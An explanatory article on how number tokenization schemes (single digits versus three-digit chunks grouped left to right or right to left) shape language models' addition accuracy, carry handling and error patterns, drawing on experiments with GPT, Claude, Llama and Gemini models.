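# How number tokenization shapes numeric representations and arithmetic circuits in language models

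## How language models split numbers into tokens

Number tokenization turns a written number, such as 8302080, into the units that a language model processes, called tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, and the model receives only these. Long numbers, unlike common English words, are usually split, and developers have adopted several incompatible ways of splitting them. The choice determines which digits share a token and how many tokens the model must write to give an answer. It affects how accurately models calculate. It also affects what researchers find when they study how a model does arithmetic, because a mechanism found in a model that receives one digit at a time may not exist in a model that receives three at a time.

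### From text to hidden states

Every tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, the list of strings that count as tokens. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has 50,257 tokens and that of its GPT-4o has 200,000, according to *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenizers. The model receives only a token's index in that list, and the index has no arithmetic meaning. If 578 and 579 both have tokens, nothing in the input shows that they are consecutive or that both begin with a 5. The model has to learn such facts from the text in which the tokens appear.

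A language model stores what it learns about an individual token in the token's embedding, the vector with which that token enters the network. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 24-layer models to compare tokenizers in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, and each embedding in those models is a list of 1,536 numbers. The layers then update these vectors one after another. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions. For example, it can bring information about both operands (the numbers to be added) to the position of the equals sign. The MLP works on each position separately, using thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds its contribution to the MLP's output.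 A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Most research on how models do arithmetic involves reading hidden states, or changing them and observing the effect on the answer.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run is called a forward pass and produces one token.

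A language model produces one token per forward pass, so tokenization determines how much of an answer it must compute at once. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates this with 347 + 231 = 578. A model with a token for 578 reads four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and must compute all three digits of the answer in one pass. A model that splits numbers into digits reads eight tokens and computes the answer over three passes, producing only the 5 in the first. A random guess among the valid number tokens is right one time in 1,000 for the first model and one time in 10 on each pass for the second. The odds of guessing the whole answer are the same, since (1/10)³ = 1/1000, but training corrects a model token by token. The digit-by-digit model therefore receives a separate correction for each digit, while the other receives a single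 correction for the whole number, with no indication of which digit was wrong.

### Four ways to cut a number

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single characters, makes the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Without a special rule for digits, the resulting tokenizer is irregular, because a string of digits has its own token only if it appeared often enough in the training text. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3's vocabulary has tokens for nearly all three-digit multiples of ten but no clear structure beyond that, so 710 can have a token while 711 has none. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of periodic structure in number embeddings, reports that GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the thousand numbers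 from 0 to 999.

Longer numbers then split wherever the available tokens allow. The GPT-2 tokenizer splits 2249 as 2|249, 2250 as 22|50 and 2251 as 225|1. The first token therefore stands for thousands in 2249, hundreds in 2250 and tens in 2251, so a model can hardly apply the same addition procedure to all three.

The simplest remedy is a single-digit tokenizer, which makes every digit its own token. Ten tokens then cover all whole numbers, and a number has as many tokens as digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tabulates token counts where numbers gain a digit. Going from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100 adds a token in Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, while all four numbers are single tokens in Meta's Llama 3.

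Llama 3 has a three-digit tokenizer, with one token for each string of one, two or three digits. Buckley (2024) counts 1,110 such tokens (10 + 100 + 1,000), which includes strings with leading zeros, such as 080. The tokenizer splits longer strings of digits into several tokens.

A pretokenizer uses a search pattern to cut the text into pieces before BPE starts merging. As Meister and colleagues explain, BPE merges characters only within a piece, so no token can be larger than the pattern allows. The usual pattern for digits is `\p{N}{1,3}`, which matches one to three digits and takes as many as it can. The search starts at the front of the number, so any short group comes last. This left-to-right chunking splits 1234567 into 123|456|7 in an example from *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026).

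The pattern only limits how many digits a token can have, though, and the final split also depends on the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has no token for 123, the tokenizer splits it further, into 1|23 in an example from *TokSuite*. In an extreme case from *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, a vocabulary trained with a different algorithm, UnigramLM, contained the ten single digits but no multi-digit tokens, even though the pattern allowed up to three digits.

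Right-to-left chunking uses the same 1,110 tokens but groups digits from the end, as people do when they write commas, so 1234567 becomes 1|234|567. The pattern must also check that the digits remaining after each group divide into complete threes. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, built such a tokenizer for an open model with 400 billion parameters. On documents with very long strings of digits, this check caused so much backtracking that a single text could take minutes. They replaced the pattern with a sequence of simpler steps that caps runs at 510 digits, splits off the first one or two digits where necessary and cuts the rest into threes. The splits are identical for runs of up to 510 digits.

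### Which models use which

Research papers often don't say how their models tokenize numbers. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned number tokenization, and 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference.

Existing lists of how models tokenize numbers go out of date quickly because developers change tokenizers between generations. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, a comparison of number tokenizers, lists DeepSeek as using single-digit tokens, based on DeepSeek-V2. Baeumel and colleagues inspected published vocabularies and also found single-digit tokens in DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-Math, but they found multi-digit tokens in the later DeepSeek-R1. The two lists are compatible because they describe different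 DeepSeek models. Microsoft also switched from single-digit to multi-digit tokens between Phi-3 and Phi-4, as did Meta between Llama 2 and Llama 3.

The survey's categories are coarse. Baeumel and colleagues looked up the largest integer with its own token. This method puts GPT-2, whose number vocabulary has gaps, in the same "multi-digit" class as Llama 3, and it does not record the direction of chunking. *Benford's Curse* (2025), a study of digit bias, uses the same two classes and puts OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, in the multi-digit one. Other papers give firmer information for some families. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, list tokens for all one-, two- and three-digit numbers in OpenAI's recent open models, and single digits in Qwen. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model of that name, from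 August 2026, uses the plain left-to-right digit pattern. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists DeepSeek-3.2, Llama 4, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that cut text by pattern before tokenizing, but the presence of a pattern reveals little about how a model groups digits, since Qwen 3's version isolates single digits.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, which makes it harder to determine how Claude splits numbers. Singh and Strouse listed Claude 2.1 as irregular. Buckley tested Claude 3 indirectly by asking it to copy "1000" while limiting the number of tokens it could return. It returned nothing with a limit of one token (an unexplained extra token seems to precede the number), "1" with a limit of two, and "1000" with a limit of three. This fits the split 1|000 rather than 100|0, which suggests that Claude 3 groups digits from right to left. However, the pattern that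 Meister and colleagues reverse-engineered from Claude has the same one-to-three-digit groups as GPT-4o's, which fill from the left.

Newer measurements do not resolve the disagreement. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) used Anthropic's token-counting service in September 2026 to count tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. As a number grew from one digit to forty, the count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and at every third digit after that. These counts show that digits are grouped in threes, but not from which end, because a number of k digits fills k/3 tokens, rounded up, in either direction. Desyatirikov nevertheless interprets them as showing groups formed from the start of the number. Buckley's result may also be out of date. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Anthropic changed the tokenizer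 with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

There is even less evidence about how Google's Gemini splits numbers. Buckley lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as splitting them into chunks from left to right, but describes no test for this entry, and Google's open Gemma models split numbers into single digits.

| Models | Number tokenizer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3 | Irregular | Singh and Strouse; *TokSuite* |
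| GPT-4o, OpenAI's open models | Three-digit, left to right | *TokEval*; Dutulescu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 to 3.2 | Three-digit, left to right | Hugging Face; *TokSuite* |
| Trinity Large | Three-digit, right to left | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen up to 3 | Single-digit | Baeumel and colleagues; *TokSuite* |
| DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-Coder, DeepSeek-Math, Phi-3 | Single-digit | Hugging Face; Baeumel and colleagues |
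| DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, OLMo 2 | Multi-digit, direction not recorded | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Claude since version 3 | Not public; three digits per token, direction disputed | Buckley; Desyatirikov |
| Gemini | Unconfirmed | Buckley |

### One sum under three tokenizers

Singh and Strouse use the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 to show what the direction of chunking does. The regular schemes cut it as follows:

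```
single digits    8|3|0|2|0|8|0  +  3|5|2|9|4|5|6  =  1|1|8|3|1|5|3|6
left to right    830|208|0      +  352|945|6      =  118|315|36
right to left    8|302|080      +  3|529|456      =  11|831|536
```

Right-to-left chunks make this easy. The last tokens give 080 + 456 = 536, the middle ones 302 + 529 = 831, and the first ones 8 + 3 = 11. Each answer token depends on one token from each operand, plus a possible carry. The tokens are aligned, meaning that corresponding tokens of the operands and the answer cover the same place values. Single-digit tokens are always aligned in this sense, although their order of appearance may not match, as here, where the answer has eight digits and the operands have seven.

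When the same sum is split left to right, the answer's tokens don't line up with the operands' tokens. The operand tokens 830 and 352 run from the millions down to the ten-thousands, but the answer's first token, 118, starts one place higher. It is the sum of 83 and 35, the first two digits of each operand token. The next token, 315, depends on the leftover 0 from 830 joined to the 20 from 208, and the leftover 2 from 352 joined to the 94 from 945. These give 020 + 294 = 314, plus a carry of 1 from 80 + 56 = 136. The final token, 36, is the rest of that 136, so it also depends on two tokens in each operand. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add far more accurately with right-to-left chunks.

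Left-to-right chunks align whenever the lengths of both operands and the answer leave the same remainder when divided by three. Two seven-digit numbers with a seven-digit sum therefore align, but a final carry that makes the sum eight digits long breaks the alignment. This happens for about 60% of random pairs of seven-digit numbers.

When the chunks do align, one rule describes the whole addition. Number the chunks from the right, starting at 0, and write a_i and b_i for the operands' chunks, c_i for the answer's, and B for the base, which is 10 for single digits and 1000 for right-to-left chunks of three. Then:

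```
c_i         = (a_i + b_i + carry_i) mod B
carry_(i+1) = 1 if a_i + b_i + carry_i is at least B, otherwise 0
```

"Mod B" means the remainder after division by B, and the first carry, carry_0, is 0. With single-digit tokens, the thousands place of the example gives 2 + 9 + 0 = 11, so the model writes 1 and carries 1. No rule of this form works when chunks are misaligned, because an answer chunk then doesn't depend on just one pair of operand chunks and a carry.

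### What a larger chunk costs and saves

The addition rule has the same form in base 10 and base 1000, but each step has to handle many more cases in base 1000. A single digit can take ten values, so one step has to handle 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of operand digits. A three-digit chunk can take a thousand values, which makes 1,000,000 pairs. The incoming carry, 0 or 1, doubles both figures. Ordinary text will include sums with every pair of digits, but no realistic body of text contains all million chunk pairs equally often. A model that uses three-digit chunks therefore needs to generalize from the pairs in its training data to the rest.

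Splitting numbers into multi-digit chunks reduces the number of steps the model takes to write them. The sum of two nine-digit numbers needs nine or ten output tokens digit by digit, but only three or four in three-digit chunks. Dutulescu and colleagues mention this gain in efficiency, which has to be weighed against the larger vocabulary of number tokens.

The other saving concerns carries. Carries move from right to left, but models write numbers from left to right, so a model has to produce the first token of an answer before any of the lower ones. To do this correctly, it must compute in advance whether the lower digits will send a carry up, which is called carry lookahead. The input already contains all the operand digits, but the model has to do this computation within a single forward pass.

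How many lower chunks a model needs to determine a carry depends on B, the number of values a chunk can take. If two aligned chunks, a and b, sum to B or more, they always produce a carry. If they sum to B − 2 or less, they never do. The carry out depends on the carry in only when a + b is B − 1. Of the B² possible pairs, B have that sum (for single digits, 0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on through 9 + 0). For random operands, the probability that a pair's carry out depends on its carry in is therefore B/B² = 1/B, or 10% for single digits and 0.1% for three-digit chunks.

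These chances accumulate over a long number. When two random seven-digit numbers are added, any of the six digits above the units can produce such a case, and the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. With right-to-left three-digit chunks, only the middle chunk can produce one, so the probability stays at about 0.1%. A model that checks only the next chunk down for a carry will therefore almost never go wrong with three-digit chunks, but with single digits it will lack information it needs in nearly half of such sums.

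Long chains of carries still occur with three-digit chunks. Two chunks add up to 999 only if all three of their digit pairs add up to 9, which has a probability of (1/10)³, the same one in a thousand. Shorter chains now fall inside a chunk, so the model has to handle them in a single step. For example, 445 + 554 = 999, but 445 + 555 = 1000. A model that works digit by digit must use the last pair of digits, two places beyond the pair it is adding, to decide whether the answer begins with 9 or 1. A model with three-digit tokens sees each operand as a single token and needs no lower chunk, but it has to tell 554 from 555 exactly.

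## Splitting the same numbers differently for a trained model

The simplest way to test how much a number tokenizer matters is to keep a trained model's weights fixed and change only how its input is split into tokens. If accuracy then changes, neither the training data nor the size of the model can be the reason. Researchers with access to the weights can replace the splitting rule and give the model different tokens for the same text. Companies that offer a model only as an online service usually accept text, not tokens, so researchers have to write the numbers in a way that makes the company's tokenizer split them differently.

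### Regrouping digits with commas

Singh and Strouse did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which both group digits in threes from left to right. No token in these models' vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so a comma always ends a group. A number written as 8,302,080 therefore reaches the model in right-to-left groups, with a separate token for each comma.

Their main test had 90 addition problems, ten for each pairing of operand lengths from seven to nine digits. The digits of numbers this long form three tokens whether they are grouped from the left or the right. Before each problem, the prompt contained one, two, four or eight solved examples with the same operand lengths and format. With one example, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved 68.5% of the problems without commas and 95.6% with them. With eight examples, it solved 75.6% and 97.8%. GPT-4 solved 84.4% without commas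 and 98.9% with them.

More examples helped the plain format more than the comma format, so examples may offset a little of the harm from left-to-right chunking. Singh and Strouse used eight examples in their later experiments, the setting most favorable to left-to-right chunking.

### Ruling out other effects of the commas

Singh and Strouse tested whether commas help because they make numbers look more like the model's training text, since people usually write large numbers with them. They replaced the comma with a space, a period, a dollar sign or a hash sign, as in 8#302#080. The choice of separator made little difference. Hardly any ordinary text contains numbers written with hash signs, so familiarity can't explain the gain.

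Separators also add tokens, which give the model more positions at which to compute and, in the answer, more forward passes. Singh and Strouse tested the effect of the extra tokens in two ways. They put commas in the left-to-right positions, as in 830,208,0, which made the prompt exactly as long as the right-to-left version. They also left the numbers plain and added one or two spaces on each side of the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the eight-example prompt from 195 tokens to 213 or 240, compared with 247 for the comma version. Neither change brought accuracy near the right-to-left level.

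Each control has a weakness the other lacks. Misplaced commas are an odd notation, and they often lowered accuracy. In some outputs Singh and Strouse inspected, GPT-3.5 had added zeros to the short last group. Extra spaces avoid this problem, but they lengthen only the prompt, so the model gets no additional passes while it writes the answer.

The benefit could also come entirely from the format of the answer. Examples with commas lead the model to write its own answer with commas, which may be easier to produce. To test this, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 plain problems together with examples whose answers had commas. Accuracy stayed well below the level it reached when the operands were also grouped right to left. This is consistent with the alignment explanation, since plain operands are still grouped left to right, and the two groupings match only for nine-digit operands.

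### Where the errors fall

To find out which problems caused the errors, Singh and Strouse generated a larger set of 1,300 problems, with 100 for each of the 13 possible combinations of lengths in which both operands and the answer have seven to nine digits. The solved examples in the prompt now matched the problem in answer length too, so they showed how long the answer should be.

With right-to-left chunks, GPT-3.5 made 25 errors on all 1,300 problems. With left-to-right chunks, it made 56 errors on the 900 problems whose answer was as long as at least one operand. On the other 400, whose answer was longer than both operands, it got 33 right, or 8.25%.

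Of the 367 wrong answers on those 400 problems, 365 had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong. The other two had the wrong length or contained no valid number. Some of the 365 also had an error in the fifth, sixth or seventh digit. The fourth digit is the first digit of the second output token, so the model wrote one correct token and then got the first digit of the next one wrong. That digit was off by one slightly more often than by some other amount, but errors of every size occurred.

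OpenAI's service also returned the five most probable tokens at each position, and in 49.6% of the failures the correct token was among them. Singh and Strouse also estimated the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely probability is spread across tokens. It was at least 2.06 nats, whether the answer was right or wrong. Ten equally probable tokens would give 2.30 nats. GPT-3.5 seems to have found the last two digits of the second token and chosen its first digit almost at random. A random choice among ten digits would be right 10% of the time, close to the observed 8.25%, so most of the 33 correct answers were probably luck.

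Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one: 24 of the 25 right-to-left errors, and 53 of the 56 left-to-right errors on problems without a longer answer. In all 24 of the former and 51 of the latter, the mistake was in the last digit of an output token. A carry from the next token is added to that digit, so a failure of carry lookahead would produce this error. The probabilities fit this explanation. In every off-by-one case, the model gave almost all the weight to two neighboring numbers, with the correct token ranked second. The entropy was about 0.45 nats, compared with roughly 0.03 when the model answered such problems correctly. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann, attributes characteristic addition errors in other models to a carry heuristic that looks only one digit ahead.

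The total number of carries in a problem did not predict errors for either direction of chunking. For left-to-right chunks, Singh and Strouse left out the 400 problems that the model nearly always failed. This result is consistent with the lookahead explanation, because the total includes carries inside a token, which need no lookahead, and at most two carries in these sums cross from one token to the next.

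Singh and Strouse also checked whether the model was wrongly substituting tokens that are common in text. They had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they used the order in which the tokenizer created its tokens as a rough measure of frequency. In 56% of the left-to-right errors, the wrong token was more common than the right one, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The off-by-one errors showed no such preference.

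### Which misalignment does the damage

Left-to-right chunking can misalign the operands with each other or the answer with the operands. Singh and Strouse suspected the mismatch between input and output. They did not report accuracy separately for operands of equal and unequal length, but their totals set limits on what it can have been:

| Digits (operands → answer) | Operands aligned with each other | Answer aligned with longer operand | Problems | Correct, left to right |
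|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7+7→7, 8+8→8, 9+9→9 | Yes | Yes | 300 | At least 244 |
| 8+7→8, 9+7→9, 9+8→9, in either order | No | Yes | 600 | At least 544 |
| 7+7→8, 8+8→9 | Yes | No | 200 | At most 33 |
| 8+7→9, in either order | No | No | 200 | At most 33 |

The second row gives the worst case, in which all 56 errors fell on problems with operands of unequal length. GPT-3.5 still solved over 90% of those problems. The third row gives the best case, in which all 33 correct answers came from problems with operands of equal length. GPT-3.5 still failed on at least 167 of those 200 problems. Whether the operands were aligned with each other therefore had little effect. Accuracy depended on whether the answer's chunks covered the same place values as those of the longer operand.

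The final carry alone doesn't explain why the 400 problems are difficult. All of them have one, because an answer can only be longer than both operands if the top digits produce a carry. But GPT-3.5 made at most 25 errors on the same problems with right-to-left chunks, where the carry doesn't shift the chunk boundaries.

Singh and Strouse also reversed their answer-format control, giving the model problems with commas and example answers without them. With one example, GPT-3.5 followed the plain format only 13.3% of the time and otherwise answered with commas. With eight examples, it followed the format 98.9% of the time but was less accurate. More examples would normally help, but here they led the model to write answers that no longer lined up with the operands.

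The fourth digit may fail because of how the operands are split. In 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36, the 3 that begins the second answer token comes from the first token of each operand plus a carry, while the 15 after it comes mainly from the second token of each. A model that computed its second answer token mainly from the operands' second tokens would get the 15 right but have no basis for the 3, which is the pattern Singh and Strouse observed.

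However, this can't be the complete explanation, because GPT-3.5 could combine digits from different tokens in other sums. Take 12345678 + 1234567 = 13580245, which splits into 123|456|78, 123|456|7 and 135|802|45. The fourth digit of the answer, 8, is the sum of the 4 at the start of the longer operand's second token, the 3 at the end of the shorter operand's first token, and a carried 1. The model solved most problems of this type. It seems to have managed when one operand was split differently from the answer, as long as the other was split the same way. The experiments do not show how it did this.

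### Repeating the problem before answering

If misaligned chunks are the obstacle, a model could remove it by first rewriting the problem with commas. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 problems without commas, along with examples whose answers began by repeating the operands with commas. For 8302080+3529456, the model would write 8,302,080+3,529,456= and then the sum. With enough examples, it did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Accuracy rose with the number of examples because the model followed the repetition format more consistently.

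Repetition works because the regrouped operands become part of the model's input, so it can add aligned chunks. Copying digits into new groups is easier than adding them, and the model can spread the copying over many forward passes. To answer directly, GPT-3.5 would have had to regroup and add the digits in the same passes, and the earlier results show that it did not do this reliably. It had the information needed to convert between the two splits but did not use it unless it wrote the result down. The control that asked only for a comma answer recovered less of the gap because the model did not write out the regrouped operands first.

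### How the gap changed between models

The June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 were as sensitive to chunk direction as the March version. The March version of GPT-4 was less sensitive, and its June version showed only a small accuracy gap between the two directions. In GPT-4 Turbo, released as a preview that November, the gap widened and overall accuracy fell slightly. Problems with a longer answer again accounted for most of the loss in each model.

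Singh and Strouse attribute this pattern to scale, assuming that GPT-4 is larger than GPT-3.5 and that GPT-4 Turbo is a smaller version of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, and size explains at most part of the pattern. The gap shrank considerably between two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart, so further training must also have contributed.

In July 2024 Buckley repeated the comma test on models from several companies. Each model received 300 additions of random numbers between 1,000,000 and 999,999,999, again with eight examples.

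| Model | Plain numbers | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98.3% |

GPT-3.5 did much worse here than in the original test, where it scored 75.6% on plain numbers. The difference probably comes from the choice of problems. If Buckley drew evenly from the whole range, about nine in ten numbers had nine digits, and about half the sums were longer than both operands. In Singh and Strouse's 90 problems, which were balanced by length, the expected share of such sums is only 23%. With these shares, the error rates from the 1,300-problem set give an expected accuracy of about 50% on Buckley's test and 74% on the original, both within two points of the observed scores. Such a model's average accuracy on "seven- to nine-digit addition"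 therefore depends heavily on how often the sum is longer than both operands.

Claude 2.1 gained the most, but commas did more than change the direction of its chunking. Its tokenizer was irregular and could split a plain number almost anywhere, while commas fixed the boundaries at every third digit. A group could still take more than one token, because the vocabulary lacks some three-digit strings, but the model made no errors.

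Buckley retested two OpenAI models on longer numbers, between 10^17 and 10^20, and the gap between scores with and without commas widened for both. GPT-3.5 scored 35.3% without commas and 85% with them, and GPT-4o scored 89.7% and 96.3%. Claude 2.1 went from 0.3% to 72.7%. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved at least 94% of both sets without commas, which Buckley attributed to right-to-left grouping. However, this compares different models, so it does not isolate the tokenizer's effect.

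### Replacing the splitting rule

With an open model, researchers can change the tokenizer directly instead of adding separators to the numbers. Hugging Face made the Llama 3 8B Instruct tokenizer group digits from right to left and changed nothing else. Averaged over different operand lengths, addition accuracy rose from 69.9% to 79.1%. After a few right-to-left examples, the model also wrote its answers in right-to-left groups, although it had been trained on left-to-right groups. Accuracy on subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly.

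The results by operand length mostly fit the alignment account. When the operands' digit count was a multiple of three and the sum did not gain a digit, the two methods gave identical results because the tokens were identical. When the operands were one or two digits longer, right-to-left chunking was clearly better. The exception was sums that gained a digit when the operands' digit count was a multiple of three. Left-to-right chunking did slightly better on these, although alignment predicts the opposite. In 999 + 111 = 1110, for example, each operand is one token under both methods, but the answer is split as 111|0 left to right and 1|110 right to left, and only the second split lines up with the operands.

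Singh and Strouse's 1,300 problems could not have revealed this exception because none of their answers had more than nine digits. Buckley's set probably contained many sums of two nine-digit numbers with a ten-digit answer, and Llama 3 70B did far better with commas on that set. The larger model or the visible separators may account for the difference. When the operands contained no cue to the new grouping, the smaller model's training on the old grouping may have affected its answers more than digit alignment did.

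In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether a model can handle text split in ways that did not occur in its training data. A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but most strings can also be spelled with shorter tokens from its vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues replaced the standard tokens in the prompt with a random finer split or with single characters, and tested three models on 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

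| Model | Performance retained, random split | Performance retained, single characters | GSM8K, standard → single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% → 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% → 66.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% → 38.1% |

Performance generally fell further as the pieces became smaller. On GSM8K, the experiment split the words as well as the numbers. Qwen's tokenizer already makes every digit its own token, so its numbers didn't change, and its loss of 8.5 points must come from the rest of the text. For the other two models, the results do not separate the effect of splitting numbers from the effect of splitting words.

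All three models had gone through instruction tuning, additional training on requests and responses. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, which lack this training, produced garbled words when the prompt was split into single characters. They could still read such input. The base version of Llama 3.1 repeated unusually split words correctly 90.8% of the time, about as often as the instruction-tuned version. But neither version could reliably tell a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both treat the input as misspelled. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model replies in normal prose. Re-splitting is therefore a workable experiment for chat models but a poor one for base models, whose failure may have nothing to do with arithmetic.

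Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Grouping the digits right to left instead of left to right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. The two main doubts about the comma experiments don't apply here, because a ten-digit number takes four tokens in either direction and neither version has separators.

This gain is hard to explain. Zheng and colleagues pooled additions with subtractions, and Hugging Face had found no significant benefit for subtraction in the closely related Llama 3. If half the problems were subtractions and these gained nothing, accuracy on additions must have risen by about 67 points. Zheng and colleagues also did not report how the model grouped the digits in its answers on this task. Across their other tests, models usually answered in standard tokens. If Llama did so here, its left-to-right answers would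 not have lined up with the regrouped operands, so alignment could not explain the improvement.

Splitting numbers more finely did not bring the same benefit in tests on models that had not trained on the smaller pieces. Hugging Face also tried single digits with Llama 3 8B Instruct, and accuracy dropped quickly after the first few digits. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) put a vertical bar between the digits of each operand, which prevents any two digits from sharing a token. The prompt explained the notation, and the model wrote its answer in the usual way. The accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct fell from 85.9% to 56.3% on additions of two, four and six digits. Versions from two earlier stages of its training also fell, from 81.6% to 62.5% and from 78.7% to 67.5%. The size of the loss is uncertain because the plain and separated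 problems were different samples and the notation was strange.

### What training on one split leaves open

A model may do poorly with a new split because the split is bad for arithmetic or because the model lacks practice with it. Llama 3's trouble with single digits is therefore not evidence against single-digit tokenizers. Training that always presents 578 as one token does little to teach a model how to assemble it from 5, 7 and 8.

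Improvement with right-to-left chunks seems safer to interpret because it occurs despite the change from the standard split, but part of it could come from practice during training. Whenever the training text contained a number such as 8,302,080, the tokenizer produced 8, 302 and 080, so the model saw right-to-left groups even though the tokenizer splits plain numbers from left to right. The test with hash signs shows that the comma itself is unnecessary. But neither this test nor the tests without separators rule out that the model applied skills it learned from numbers with commas.

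The method also leaves the model's embeddings and weights unchanged. It can show that a trained network handles one input better than another, but not what the network would have learned if the numbers in its training text had been split differently. To test that, Singh and Strouse proposed training the same architecture on the same data with different number tokenizers. They noted that a fair comparison is difficult because three-digit tokens pack more text into each token, so models trained on the same number of tokens train on different amounts of text.

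## Addition errors of frontier models under their own tokenizers

Re-splitting experiments show how a trained model handles unfamiliar tokens, but not how much its own tokenizer affects its mistakes on normally written numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in seven systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length and asked for each sum with the instruction "Write just the answer." They graded leniently, removing commas and accepting a response if any string of digits in it matched the correct sum.

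Every system except one that could run code fell well below 100% accuracy on long numbers, and most already made errors at 20 digits. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models that reason before answering do much better, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the errors are still useful because the models tested use different number tokenizers.

### Shifted operands and close carries

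Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In the first, which Bie and colleagues call a misalignment error, the model seems to have added the operands with one shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the second number one place to the right gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer beginning with 567900 counts. They checked shifts of up to ten places in either direction and required the first six digits to match. At most 20 of the million possible six-digit beginnings match, so a random answer would qualify about 0.002% of the time.

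This kind of misalignment occurs in the answer. The operands' tokens always covered the same place values, because both operands in each problem had the same length, so "shift error" is a less confusing name.

In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These totals include any carry from the right. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add up to 9, so an answer of 39 has an extra carry. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, so an answer of 20 is missing a carry. The classification uses only the leftmost wrong digit, because models write their answers from left to right.

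Close carry errors and shift errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while the other two mostly made shift errors. Across all models, about 18,000 wrong answers fit at least one pattern, and only 543 fit both. A wrong carry usually makes one or two digits wrong, while a shift makes most of them wrong.

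### Shifts of one digit and three digits

| Model | Digits per full token | Errors that fit either pattern | Most common shift | Shift errors vary with period three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 | 87.9% | 3 digits | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 77.5% | 3 digits | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 62.9% | Not given | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 digit | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 digit | No |
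| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 digit | No |

Whenever Bie and colleagues name a most common shift, it equals the number of digits in a full token. We would expect this if models sometimes pair the wrong tokens when adding. A model with three-digit tokens receives the earlier example as 555|555 + 123|456. If it adds 123 to the second 555 instead of the first, it gets 555|678|456, which is the sum with the second operand shifted three places to the right. The same mistake in a model with single-digit tokens shifts the operand by one place.

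In every model except GPT-5, the second operand nearly always moved to the right relative to the first, as if it were the shorter number. Bie and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from text, because people often write the longer number first.

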